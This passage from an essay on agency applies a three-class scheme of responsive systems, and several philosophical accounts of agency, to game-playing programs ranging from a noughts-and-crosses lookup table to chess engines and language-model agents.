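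| I | Responds directly, without memory | *R*(*t*) = *α*(*t*)*I*(*t*) + *ε*(*t*) | Simple reflexes, on/off thermostats, decision trees |
| II | Transforms the input by a fixed rule and may have memory | *R*(*t*) = *T*[*I*(*t*)] + *ε*(*t*) | Memristors, which are components whose resistance depends on past current |
| III | Changes its own rule in response to what it has done | *R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ] + *ε*ₜ, where *T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ) | Networks of living neurons, recurrent neural networks |

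Here *ε* is random noise and *α* is a factor that makes the response stronger or weaker regardless of the input. *T* is the rule that transforms the input, and *G* is the rule by which a Class III system revises *T* after each output. Kagan and colleagues hold that a system must be in Class III to be an agent, but that this isn't enough.

They don't classify any game programs, so we have to apply the scheme ourselves. The formula would put the noughts-and-crosses table in Class II, although the table seems to belong in Class I because it has no memory and always gives the same reply to the same board. Apart from noise, anyone who knows how a Class I system works can recover its input from its output. But the table maps 2,423 boards onto nine moves, so nobody could work out the board from the move. An on/off thermostat raises the same difficulty, since knowing that the heating is on doesn't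 tell us the exact temperature.

Either way, the table can't be an agent on this view. Nor can a frozen searchless network, because playing a move doesn't alter its parameters. Stockfish stores a lot of information during a search, but it uses the same method and evaluation function on every turn, so it probably belongs in Class II. Leela's training process meets the condition, since the results of its games change the network that plays the next ones. If engineers then freeze the network for a tournament, it drops back to a lower class. The scheme therefore favours learning over search, as Butlin does, but unlike him it requires the system to still be changing.

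The boundary between the upper two classes is less clear than the formulas suggest. A memristor's resistance changes with its history, but Kagan and colleagues place it in Class II because the law governing the change stays fixed. They place an electronic component that adjusts its own sensitivity in Class III, although a fixed law governs that adjustment too. The component's class depends on whether one treats its sensitivity as part of its state or as part of its rule.

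The same ambiguity affects language-model agents. One can treat the record of the game so far as memory that a fixed network reads on each turn, or as something that changes how the network responds to its next input. The first description suggests Class II and the second Class III. Kagan and colleagues put recurrent networks in Class III even though many run with fixed parameters, which gives some support to the second description.

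Reflexes may not stay in the lowest class either, since training can change the size of some of them. The scheme is most useful for ruling out systems that never change, but it doesn't distinguish acting from adjusting.

### How the accounts judge five designs

The table below applies the main accounts of agency to five systems: the noughts-and-crosses table, a frozen network that plays without search, an engine like Stockfish, a network still in reinforcement learning, and a language model that plays through a harness. Few of the philosophers and scientists behind these accounts discussed these exact designs, so most of the verdicts are inferred from the conditions they set for agency.

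| Account | Lookup table | Searchless network | Search engine | System still learning | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adlam and colleagues | No: models nothing | Unclear: may look ahead | Yes: models and scores moves | Only if it models results | Only if it models results |
| Wu | No: one reply per board | Only if it is a subject | Only if it is a subject | Only if it is a subject | Only if it is a subject |
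| McCarthy (choice) | No: compares nothing | Unclear: look-ahead may not decide | Yes: compares results | Only if it compares results | Only if it compares results |
| Dennett | Perhaps: the game may be too small | Yes: a goal predicts its moves | Yes: a goal predicts its moves | Yes, once it plays well | Yes, if goals predict its moves |
| List (free will) | No: its entries explain it | Open: a simpler account may do | No: its scoring rule explains it | Open: a simpler account may do | Open: it may have beliefs and goals |
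| Dickinson | No: ignores a new goal | No: its estimates are fixed | Partly: an engineer must edit the goal | Only if it also learns a model | Testable: change the goal during play |
| Butlin | No: never learned | Depends on how it learned | No: designers supplied its model | Yes: learns from its own effects | Yes, if it learned from its own effects |
| Kenton and co-authors | No: never adapts | No, once frozen | Only if someone updates its model | Yes: adapts to new effects | Yes, if it adapts during play |
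| Davidson | No: no belief or desire behind the move | Disputed: is a rating a belief? | Disputed: is a score a desire? | Disputed: is a reward a desire? | Disputed: its stated reasons may not be causes |
| Burge | No: one row does the work | Unclear: is there a whole individual? | Unclear: is there a whole individual? | Unclear: is there a whole individual? | Unclear: model or model plus harness? |
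| Steward | No: not an animal | No: not an animal | No: not an animal | No: not an animal | No: not an animal |
| Barandiaran and co-authors | No: doesn't maintain itself | No: doesn't maintain itself | No: doesn't maintain itself | No: doesn't maintain itself | No: doesn't maintain itself |
| Kagan and colleagues (necessary condition only) | Fails: fixed rule | Fails: fixed rule | Probably fails: fixed rule | Meets it: its rule changes | Unclear: memory or a changing rule? |
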